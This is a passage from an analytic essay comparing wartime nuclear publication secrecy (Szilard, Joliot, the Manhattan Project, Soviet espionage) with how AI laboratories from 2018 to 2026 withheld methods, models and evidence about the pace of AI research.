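Under their test, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether an effective defence exists and how hard it would be to put in place. Attackers gain most if they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it for themselves. The test covers only security, so a result could fail it and still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

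Their nuclear examples are later than Szilard's campaign. They note that the Manhattan Project was very secretive and argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have favoured attackers, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker. They add that nuclear weapons can also deter an attack. This qualification matters for 1939, because Szilard and his friends saw building a bomb first as the main defence.

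The French neutron count, published in April 1939, would have helped both sides. German physicists could use it, but they already knew that fission releases neutrons and could probably have measured a rough number within months, so they were near the top of the Goldilocks zone. The note also alarmed Thomson and helped to start the British work. On security grounds alone, publishing may have been better than complete silence. But the scheme of 31 March would have sent the figure to laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, where physicists could have warned their governments, and kept it from Germany for a while. Shevlane and Dafoe list this kind of limited circulation among researchers' options. For the neutron count, it looks better than publishing if the copies could have been kept secret, which the French doubted.

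Publishing Fermi's carbon value would probably have helped Germany only a little, because German physicists had already predicted the same figure and lacked graphite pure enough to exploit it. The British, who favoured heavy water, could have gained more from it. Again, the best course was to send the figure to allies and keep it out of the journals. The physicists at Columbia still had good reason to withhold it from Germany, because they could not know in 1940 how little use it would be there.

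The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 fits the Goldilocks zone much better than either measurement. Heisenberg had already told the German Army that uranium-235 could make an extremely powerful explosive, but the memorandum also explained how little of it a bomb would need. Several German physicists could have followed that argument, but none is known to have produced anything comparable at the time.

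Shevlane and Dafoe would also have rejected Joliot's main reason for publishing. Researchers often say that a paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to disregard this and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory had asked that in 1939, none could have justified publishing by saying that another would.

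But the question is about what every laboratory should do, and the assurance problem arises because some won't do it. A team that follows the rule while its rivals ignore it loses the credit, and the result comes out anyway. Joliot could have answered that he wanted every laboratory to keep quiet, as he more or less wrote to Szilard, and still had no reason to think the others would.

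## Disputes over what the case teaches, 2021–2022

Earlier theoretical work was mostly about whether to publish a dangerous result. In 2021 and 2022, several writers looked at what happened after American physicists stopped publishing. Soviet spies copied the secrets, the US government took control of them, and a bomb project that began out of fear of Germany continued after Germany's defeat. The writers drew conflicting lessons, partly because they were judging different stages of the story.

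### Did Szilard's secrets matter?

Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the broadest of these studies in 2022. He compared the bomb's history to an account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land, which can warn of dangers but is not a map. He expected AI to differ in important ways, since it is not a weapon and companies, rather than governments at war, may compete to build it.

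He names sixteen people who seem to have changed the course of the bomb's development, some of them by a year or more. He concedes that the list favours people whose actions happened to have large effects. He says individuals mattered less for the basic ideas, since the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, independently of Szilard. They mattered more in getting officials to act, as when Mark Oliphant flew in to rescue the neglected British report on the bomb. Szilard said after the war that Congress should create a medal for meddling foreigners and give the first one to Oliphant.

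Ord credits Szilard with two successes, government involvement and secrecy. Grace had already found that the first was small. Ord's case for the second is largely that Fermi's silence about graphite "probably forced the German reliance" on heavy water, a claim that depends entirely on the story that Park and colleagues undermined in 2025. He concedes in a footnote that publication might not have helped Germany, which seems to have missed the Soviet paper on graphite.

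His other example of useful secrecy is Turner's note on plutonium, which he thinks could have moved other countries towards plutonium bombs. But German physicists came close to the idea on their own, and the British had it by early 1941. Among the countries working on fission, the Soviet Union therefore probably had the most to gain from the note.

Ord's argument that feasibility was itself a vital secret does not depend on graphite. He compares a bomb programme to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. A government that spends too little, or spends on something impossible, gets nothing for its money. If a government sees a one-in-ten chance that $2 billion will buy a bomb, it is in effect paying $20 billion per bomb. Once another country has exploded one, the price falls to close to $2 billion.

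The British report of 1941 shows that such a judgement can matter a great deal even when the details are wrong. It estimated that a plant for uranium bombs would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. The report still persuaded the US government, because it concluded that a bomb could be built in time for the war. Szilard's unpublished reactor paper contained a smaller secret of the same kind, that a reactor of uranium and graphite would very probably work.

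### How long did the secrets last?

Ord's most direct advice about AI, which he draws from Soviet espionage at Los Alamos, is that safety research has to proceed alongside work on making AI more powerful. Some people had proposed leaving safety and control until just before AI reached general intelligence. Ord objects that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would have its key ideas stolen within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time to work on safety.

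The dates he gives allow a rough check:

| What the Soviets learned from spies | When British or American scientists first had the idea | When the Soviets learned it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb was feasible | By July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Reactors could make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
| Reactors could run on natural uranium | July 1939 | March 1943 | 44 months |

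The last two delays are longer than two years. They fit Ord's range only if they are measured from the experiments that confirmed each idea, in early 1941 for plutonium and December 1942 for the reactor. Szilard had helped keep both ideas out of the journals. He deserves only part of the credit, because the Soviet project lost priority after the German invasion of June 1941 and few people in Moscow were looking for such things.

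The Soviet Union also needed more than stolen ideas to build a bomb. Its spies delivered a summary of the British report in September 1941, but it had to find uranium and build reactors before its first test in August 1949, four years after the American one. So the history supports the claim that ideas leak more strongly than the claim that a leader loses its advantage when they do.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) distinguishes between two ways AI might progress. If progress depends on a few abstract insights, a spy can steal them as easily as a bomb design. If it depends mainly on building larger systems with known methods (the "scaling hypothesis"), stolen ideas matter less, because the thief still needs the computers. A spy could still pass on engineering details, but a good researcher's sense of which problems are worth trying is much harder to steal. The comparison with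 uranium is limited because a trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief can copy the product itself as well as the instructions for making it.

Spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's staff, but they passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. The two most important, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, acted from conviction. Hall, who was nineteen, told his contact that the Soviet Union should not face a peace conference exposed to blackmail. He had decided alone that sharing the secret was good for the world, so his case resembles the unilateralist's curse.

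A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has one chance in a thousand of passing it on, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is 2% with 20 people, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. The real risk varied from person to person, since senior staff were overrepresented among the spies, but a result known to a handful of physicists in 1940 was much safer than one known across a vast project in 1944.

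How much the spying helped is less certain. The historian David Holloway estimated that without it the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything they received. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, and even Gordin agrees that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty.

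Fuchs and Hall got past guards, background checks and censors. Breit's committee had none of these, so it could not have stopped a determined spy. But Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany, and as far as Ord can tell, German spies accomplished little. Voluntary silence can work against a rival that learns mainly from journals, as long as few people know the secret.

### Was there a race?

Szilard's fear of a German bomb led him to ask for both secrecy and an American bomb. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2022 that AI researchers might do something like the second. They might come to believe that a dangerous rival, most likely China, was about to build advanced AI, and back a crash programme to get there first. That July, Belfield and Christian Ruhl applied the warning to military technology in general in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,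 calling such programmes "mistaken sprints".

Germany decided against an all-out bomb project in 1942, partly because its officials expected one to take three or four years, too long to matter in the war. The Manhattan Project therefore had no German bomb to deter. Belfield thinks its main effect was to bring about nuclear weapons earlier, perhaps by a decade. Ord's spending figures fit this argument. The United States spent only $15 million of the project's $1.83 billion before September 1942, so more than 99% of the money was spent after Germany's decision.

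Belfield's other main example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1960, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, American intelligence lowered its estimate to four Soviet missiles, compared with about forty American ones.

The best reply is that the physicists could not have known. Ord thinks racing Germany was a reasonable way to ensure that Hitler never had the only atomic weapons, even though signs of American work slightly sped up the German project. Otto Frisch later said he had gone ahead because the idea was fairly obvious and some German had very probably had it too. Belfield largely accepts this defence for the early years, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article grants that not every sprint is a mistake.

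The years after 1942 remain in dispute, and Belfield has the better case about them. Better intelligence might have corrected the mistake, but the Allies did very little spying on the German project until after the Normandy landings, which Ord finds puzzling. Part of the popular image of a close race came later. In *bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), a blog post, Wellerstein says that the Manhattan Project's publicists played up the race in 1945 because it made good drama and seemed to justify the project. He adds that the scientists who had lobbied for the bomb did fear a German one.

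Szilard's part in the sprint was probably smaller than Belfield's account suggests, because Washington acted in response to the British report of 1941. But that report grew out of the memorandum by Frisch and Peierls, who also feared Germany, so the argument still holds.

The case also shows a limit to the rule Szilard urged on Fermi in 1939, to assume the worst and take precautions. If the alarm is false, withholding a paper means some lost credit and delay, but building the weapon first still creates the weapon. The same 10% chance of danger could easily justify withholding a paper but not building a weapon.

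### Could scientists steer anything?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, drew a harsher conclusion from the physicists' dealings with government. Their report covers Szilard's and Niels Bohr's attempts to influence how governments used and controlled the bomb, nearly all of which failed. In *Linkpost*, a short review of the report, Langosco (2022) distinguishes two versions of its thesis. The weak version is that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. The strong version is that to affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco accepts the weak version but is not fully convinced by the strong one.

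Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) tells much of the same history. In the 1920s Szilard dreamed of a "Bund", an order of gifted, selfless young people who would guide society. He went on hoping that scientists would have a say in how the bomb was used, but officials in Washington gave them none. When a scientist in England urged James Conant, one of the heads of American war research, to speed up work on fission, Conant ended the conversation because the man was "out of channels". Vannevar Bush told Ernest Lawrence to raise complaints inside the organisation or stay outside it. In 1945 Szilard proposed to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, that scientists should advise the Cabinet on the bomb. Byrnes disliked the idea and Szilard's manner.

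Bush himself had risen by going around official channels. After seeking support from Roosevelt's closest adviser, he won the president's approval for a new research agency in a meeting of less than ten minutes. According to Palladium, Bush succeeded because he understood the state, had allies used to working in a hierarchy, and left policy to politicians and generals.

This account conflicts with Ord's over who got the American project moving. Ord credits Oliphant and Lawrence. In Palladium's version, Bush put off Lawrence, disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report, and went to the president only when the official copy arrived. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since Lawrence's complaints led Bush to order an outside review. But if Bush was waiting for the official copy, Oliphant's journey mattered less than the British committee that wrote the report. The committee's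 members were scientists without political power who had been given a formal way to advise their government, so their influence supports the weak version of the thesis and counts against the strong one.

Breit's committee is a bigger problem for the strong version of the claim. Breit was not a political decision-maker, yet American journals stopped printing sensitive papers on fission within a few weeks of his first letters to editors.

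Breit succeeded partly because he asked for something that scientists already controlled. Physicists wrote the papers and edited the journals, so nobody had to persuade a president. In 1945, Szilard failed to influence the use of a weapon that belonged to the Army. The episode suggests that scientists without political office can decide what to publish, at least until they depend on the government for money, but that this gives them little say over what others build from their work. It also bears out the weak version of the thesis, since Breit belonged to a respected institution and Szilard, who had argued for secrecy much longer, was left off the committee.

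Szilard did win one political campaign. After the war he fought to take control of atomic energy away from the Army, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it to a civilian commission. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suspected that Szilard had written the law. The act also made nuclear secrecy a permanent part of American law.

### Secrecy that outlived its purpose

Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, is named after a category of information created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It describes how secrecy that its founders expected to be temporary became permanent. In a review of the book, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Wilson (2021) points to moments when this might have gone differently. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, wanted to control nuclear materials more than documents. Early in 1946, while Congress was writing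 the act, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson writes that without this leak, the category of restricted data might never have existed.

The reasons for secrecy kept changing, as Wellerstein describes in his reply to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of his book. At first physicists hoped that German scientists would not think of chain reactions. Then officials wanted to keep Congress from cancelling the Manhattan Project and to surprise Japan. Later they wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and later still to keep the bomb from other countries and terrorists. Secrecy continued after a threat ended because the institutions and rules set up for one purpose could be used for the next.

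Some of what secrecy protected had little to do with bomb design. After the Cold War, Wilson notes, the government disclosed that it had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests and that doctors in the 1940s had conducted radiation experiments on patients without their informed consent. Trying to keep a secret could also help reveal it. When the journalist Howard Morland worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and encyclopedias in 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing it, which suggested that he was right.

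Some of this history does not count against voluntary secrecy. The physicists' own part of the system ended in 1946, although John Tate's letter in APS News shows that he expected criticism for printing the withheld papers. The government's part lasted, but a government building a secret weapon would have classified its work even if Szilard had never written to Joliot, and the British and Soviet projects were secret too. A more plausible criticism is that the physicists got editors and authors used to review, and that officials took over a working system without having to argue for it.

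In a passage quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Wellerstein suggests that information may be a candidate for secrecy if others are unlikely to discover it independently, if its possible harms are large compared with its benefits, and if someone can control it. Judging by what German physicists worked out for themselves, Turner's idea fails the first condition and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum does better. But nobody in 1940 could have been sure which result others would discover independently, so the conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance.

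He had also noticed that opponents of nuclear secrecy often accepted the need for some of it, but believed that only they were wise enough to draw the line. His one firm warning to people working on AI, virology and other sensitive subjects is that secrecy systems are "easier to create than to un-create". In the same discussion, the historian Michael Falcone compares the quarrel between Szilard and Joliot with the Asilomar conference and asks whether AI will follow either pattern. Falcone doubts that scientists can settle such questions among themselves, and fears that without wider political debate a permanent class of technical officials will settle them.

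### Restraint, or a lead for one side?

Under the publication schemes Szilard proposed in 1935 and 1939, physicists would have continued working on chain reactions but shared the results only among friendly laboratories. The schemes were meant to hold Germany back while others went ahead, and from the autumn of 1939 Szilard was also asking the American government to pay for the work.

The Manhattan Project gives little support to the argument that a lead makes restraint possible because whoever is safely ahead can slow down. Its lead over Germany was far larger than its scientists knew, partly because both sides kept their work secret. On AI races, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model in which a small lead makes the leader take more risks, although it also mentions a later model in which a lagging competitor may cut corners because it is far behind.

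Secrecy also hindered an attempt at agreement. In 1944 Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to try to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt seemed receptive, but Churchill rejected the idea, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched. By then Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb for three years. Ord concludes that the Allies would have lost little by telling Stalin, though he is unsure that it would have prevented the Cold War. The prospects look worse in the introduction to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues' discussion, according to which Stalin distrusted the West and was very unlikely to have accepted international control so early.

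Secrecy also made the work less safe. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it could not, but wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking their work. Ord is uneasy about this because weapon designers later made a serious mistake in a calculation they had studied for longer. In 1954 they assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion, and the bomb exploded with about three times the force they had predicted. Outside reviewers might have missed that error too, but secrecy prevented them from checking the calculation.

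By late 1944, some people at Los Alamos knew that Germany had no bomb project to fear. Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German bomb, asked to leave and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason.

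## Self-imposed secrecy at AI laboratories, 2018–2026

Since 2018, AI organisations have withheld methods, trained models, and evidence of how fast their research is going. These three kinds of secrecy work differently. Methods, such as how to design and train a system, are the equivalent of what was in the papers American physicists withheld in 1940. A trained model is the result of applying those methods, a large file of numbers called weights, which anyone with enough computing power can run. Evidence of pace includes the test scores of unreleased models and estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's own research.

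Only the withholding of methods closely resembles Szilard's campaign. Withholding a model has no close counterpart, because physicists in 1940 had no bomb or reactor to hide. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to the public release of a powerful general-purpose model. Withholding papers also hid the physicists' pace, but only as a side effect, and Flerov noticed that fission papers were missing from the journals.

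The AI organisations did not justify their decisions by pointing to Szilard, so most comparisons with 1939 and 1940 go beyond what they wrote. These are the main cases:

| What the organisation withheld | From whom | Stated reason | For how long | What others published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: most new research results, from 2018 | Everyone outside MIRI | Results might help others build dangerous AI, and research would go faster | No fixed end | Unknown |
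| OpenAI: the full GPT-2 model, 2019 | The public | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Nearly nine months | A similar model, after six months |
| OpenAI: how it built GPT-4, 2023 | The public and competitors | Competition and safety | No fixed end | Details of a comparable model, after 16 months |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Everyone except selected organisations | Its hacking ability | About two months, until a similar model came out with safeguards | Rival models with strong hacking ability, by December |
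| Anthropic: evidence on the pace of its research, 2026 | The public and other developers | It could speed up other developers | No fixed end | Rough estimates from public data |

### Withholding methods

MIRI, which had commissioned the research on Szilard, adopted the strictest policy. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

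MIRI was trying to work out basic concepts for aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen task. Its executive director, Nate Soares, could not tell whether success would also help people build such systems. The results might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers any faster. Or they might be like probability theory, which helped researchers invent programs that recognise cats in photographs. McMillan and Abelson had the same difficulty in 1940, when they published on neptunium without seeing where it led. MIRI therefore treated every result as possibly dangerous until somebody had thought it through.

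MIRI had reasons for secrecy besides danger. Soares thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time and that few outsiders would use them. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats because they did not have to worry about misuse while coming up with ideas. Szilard never claimed that secrecy would improve the research.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and outside researchers working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone else was to find it independently. Szilard's scheme of March 1939 avoided some of these drawbacks because copies of papers would go to friendly laboratories. MIRI's default was to share results with nobody, though it kept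 the option of sharing them with selected groups.

Two years later, MIRI's newsletter *2020 updates and strategy* reported limited progress on the research directions MIRI had started in 2017. It quoted Soares as saying that these had "largely failed", in the sense that he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in them to make them their main work. Secrecy may have had little to do with this, since the problem was very hard. When MIRI announced its secrecy policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would at least generate data about its consequences. It has generated very little, because outsiders cannot tell whether the withheld ideas were dangerous, wrong or already known elsewhere. Historians can at least check what the physicists gave up when the *Physical Review* withheld their papers.

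OpenAI restricted publication more gradually. In its Charter of April 2018, the company forecast that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In March 2023, its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The Charter had not mentioned competition as a reason to publish less. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons at the time.

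Demis Hassabis of DeepMind suggested to TIME that the industry might have to end its habit of publishing its findings. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published research on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress.

Competitors soon published details of how they had built models comparable to OpenAI's. In July 2024 Meta published the size, computing power and quantity of training data of a model roughly as capable as the original GPT-4. That September OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, with an account of how it had trained it. Neither publication revealed OpenAI's own methods, but a competitor mainly needs a working method, even if it differs from OpenAI's.

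The fullest comparison with fission comes from this period, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that American laboratories were about to lose their most important ideas to China. He relied on the standard story of Fermi's graphite measurement, which Park and colleagues cast doubt on a year later.

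Aschenbrenner's argument about AI does not depend on the graphite episode. He distinguishes a model's weights from "algorithmic secrets", the ideas that make training work better, and in 2024 he thought the ideas needed protection sooner than the weights did. He estimated that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having ten times the computing power or more. He thought laboratories could protect them because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. As an example, he pointed to trading firms that keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

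Aschenbrenner did not expect voluntary secrecy to be enough. A laboratory that accepts a 10% slowdown for security loses ground to rivals that do not, even if all of them would prefer that everyone accepted it. This is an assurance problem like the one in 1939. He proposed vetted staff, isolated data centres and government help, an arrangement closer to Los Alamos than to Breit's committee.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that the leading American laboratories would pull far ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the laboratories had stopped publishing. This has not clearly happened. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the best closed models were still only about six months ahead in August 2026, as they had been for several years. Rivals may have discovered the missing methods independently or stolen them, as Aschenbrenner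 feared. The true lead may be longer, because companies have stronger models they have not released.

### Withholding models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. This practice is known as staged release. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right, but wanted researchers to start discussing such choices before models became more dangerous.

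OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so anyone who could pay for the training could reproduce the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made a copy and would release it. After talking with OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to, because he thought a habit of caution would matter more than this particular model. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a copy that had cost about $50,000 to train. They argued that others could make one too, since they had been able to.

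Leahy behaved rather like Fermi, who went along with colleagues he disagreed with. Gokaslan and Cohen had better grounds for Joliot's argument than Joliot did, because his team had only one real rival, while the method for GPT-2 was public and many groups could find $50,000. One person's restraint achieved little when two others decided differently, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so GPT-2 may not have been dangerous enough to be a good test of staged release.

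In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview over a more serious danger, saying that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure how much better it was at finding them in practice.

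Project Glasswing resembles the scheme of 31 March 1939 more closely than staged release does, because it let a trusted group use the model while everyone else waited. Even a short delay also gave programmers time to remove some of the danger permanently, an advantage the physicists lacked.

The delay was indeed short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to break into a particular test network. By December the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, could break into a much harder one. Anthropic could give defenders a head start of some months but had no control over how soon other companies would catch up.

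Companies also withhold models without giving a reason. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased system called Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He could only guess why the company had not released it. It might be a specialised internal tool, it might be dangerous, or its release might speed up competitors. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so withholding a model from the public need not slow its developer.

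### Withholding the pace of progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal performance data, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

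Most of the best evidence for this is not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

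The remaining evidence supports a much vaguer conclusion. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, but readers cannot check this finding.

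A company that withholds a model for good safety reasons also makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast the technology is moving. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with what METR disclosed about the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly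 exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded more definite than the evidence behind it.

This mattered because Anthropic's safety commitments refer to the speed of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have reached that judgement from the public report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had noted that the company's February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

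Ord argues that the bomb's feasibility was itself a vital secret. The equivalent here is that AI can greatly speed up AI research, which METR was free to publish and rivals probably already knew from their own work. This raises doubt about what the cuts protected. The hidden details could still save rivals time by showing which approaches work, but outsiders cannot estimate how much.

### The commercial motive

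Physicists in 1939 lost credit by staying silent, whereas an AI company that keeps a method to itself usually gains an advantage over its competitors. There was some commercial interest in fission at the time, since the French hoped to develop nuclear power, but it gave them a reason to publish first.

Commercial secrecy changes the assurance problem. In the earlier example with six laboratories, each one lost 5 points of credit by staying silent. If a laboratory instead gains 5 points in profit, it will stay silent however little it trusts the others. This is probably why the leading companies could stop publishing their main methods by 2023 without an agreement, a register of members or anyone in Breit's position. The pressure from researchers who want to publish, which Bostrom had noted in 2017, evidently did not outweigh the commercial value of secrecy.

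The commercial motive for secrecy makes a company's stated reasons harder to judge. Anderson gave up something valuable by holding back his thesis in 1940, and this was some evidence that he took the danger seriously. A company that withholds a profitable method provides no such evidence. Restricting a model is stronger evidence because the company gives up sales, though it may also gain publicity from calling its product too dangerous to sell.

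In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) takes the suspicion further, arguing that the biggest companies would love to stop competing with one another and be protected from China. If the government accepted that superintelligent AI threatened human survival, he argues, it would have to excuse them from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The antitrust issue he raises is a real difference from 1939, when physicists could agree to withhold papers without worrying about it. But a company can profit from a warning that is also true, and Epoch AI's tests of Mythos are better evidence about the danger than anyone's opinion of Anthropic's motives.

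The cuts to METR's report are the hardest case. Anthropic's competitors would like to have any information that would speed up other developers, so Anthropic had reason to remove the same passages whether its concern was safety or profit. Anthropic may be sincere. A reviewer with no stake in the company could decide which cuts safety required, but METR had no power to overrule Anthropic.

### Who stands where Joliot stood?

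Developers of open-weight models are the most obvious counterparts to Joliot, because they can make other companies' restraint pointless by publishing. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, released a letter supporting open weights on 24 July 2026. More than 270 had signed it by 3 August. Astral Codex Ten lists OpenAI among the supporters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest companies are united against open competition. Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities.

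Supporters of open weights argue, much as Joliot did, that withholding models protects nobody, because criminals will get them anyway. They add that other people can use the models to defend themselves.

Joliot's team was level with Columbia, while open-weight developers mostly release what the leading companies could do some months earlier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also describes a gap of only a few months. These developers therefore limit how long the leading companies can keep a secret, but rarely prevent them from having one. There are also many such developers, and the best open-weight models come from China. For Americans who want secrecy so that the US stays ahead of China, Chinese developers occupy both Joliot's position and Germany's, because they are publishing and are also the rival to be excluded. An appeal like Szilard's, from one friendly laboratory to another, is unlikely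 to work with them.

Researchers disagree about how much harm open weights can do. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that can significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a very large disaster. But it also argues that open weights help safety researchers and make society more aware of AI, which could reduce even larger risks from later systems.

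Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worries less about openness than he did when OpenAI was founded. He assumed then that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them compete with the leading laboratories. But advanced AI turned out to need enormous computing power, and people who download a model can use it but cannot easily build a better one. He is now neutral on open weights. He argues that if leading companies stay six months ahead, they will have time to warn of dangers and prepare for them. He expects the first serious misuse to be limited, and governments to react strongly to it.

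METR's findings weaken this reassurance. If progress is now twice as fast, a six-month lead contains about as much progress as a year did before, so society has the same time to prepare for a larger change. A government that reacts after the first attack can ban new releases, but it cannot recall files people have already downloaded, just as no one could recall Joliot's note once *Nature* had printed it.

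### Is there anything like Breit's committee?

Breit's system depended on the editors of a few journals. AI researchers routinely post papers in an open online repository without peer review, as Axios noted in 2018. No editor has the position that Tate had at the *Physical Review*, and a company can release a model by putting the file online.

Like Breit's specialists, METR reads sensitive material and advises on it. But Breit's committee decided what authors could print, whereas METR could print only what Anthropic allowed. METR also studied Anthropic by agreement and, according to Lorica, did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress should demand to see the full report. Legislators could then examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

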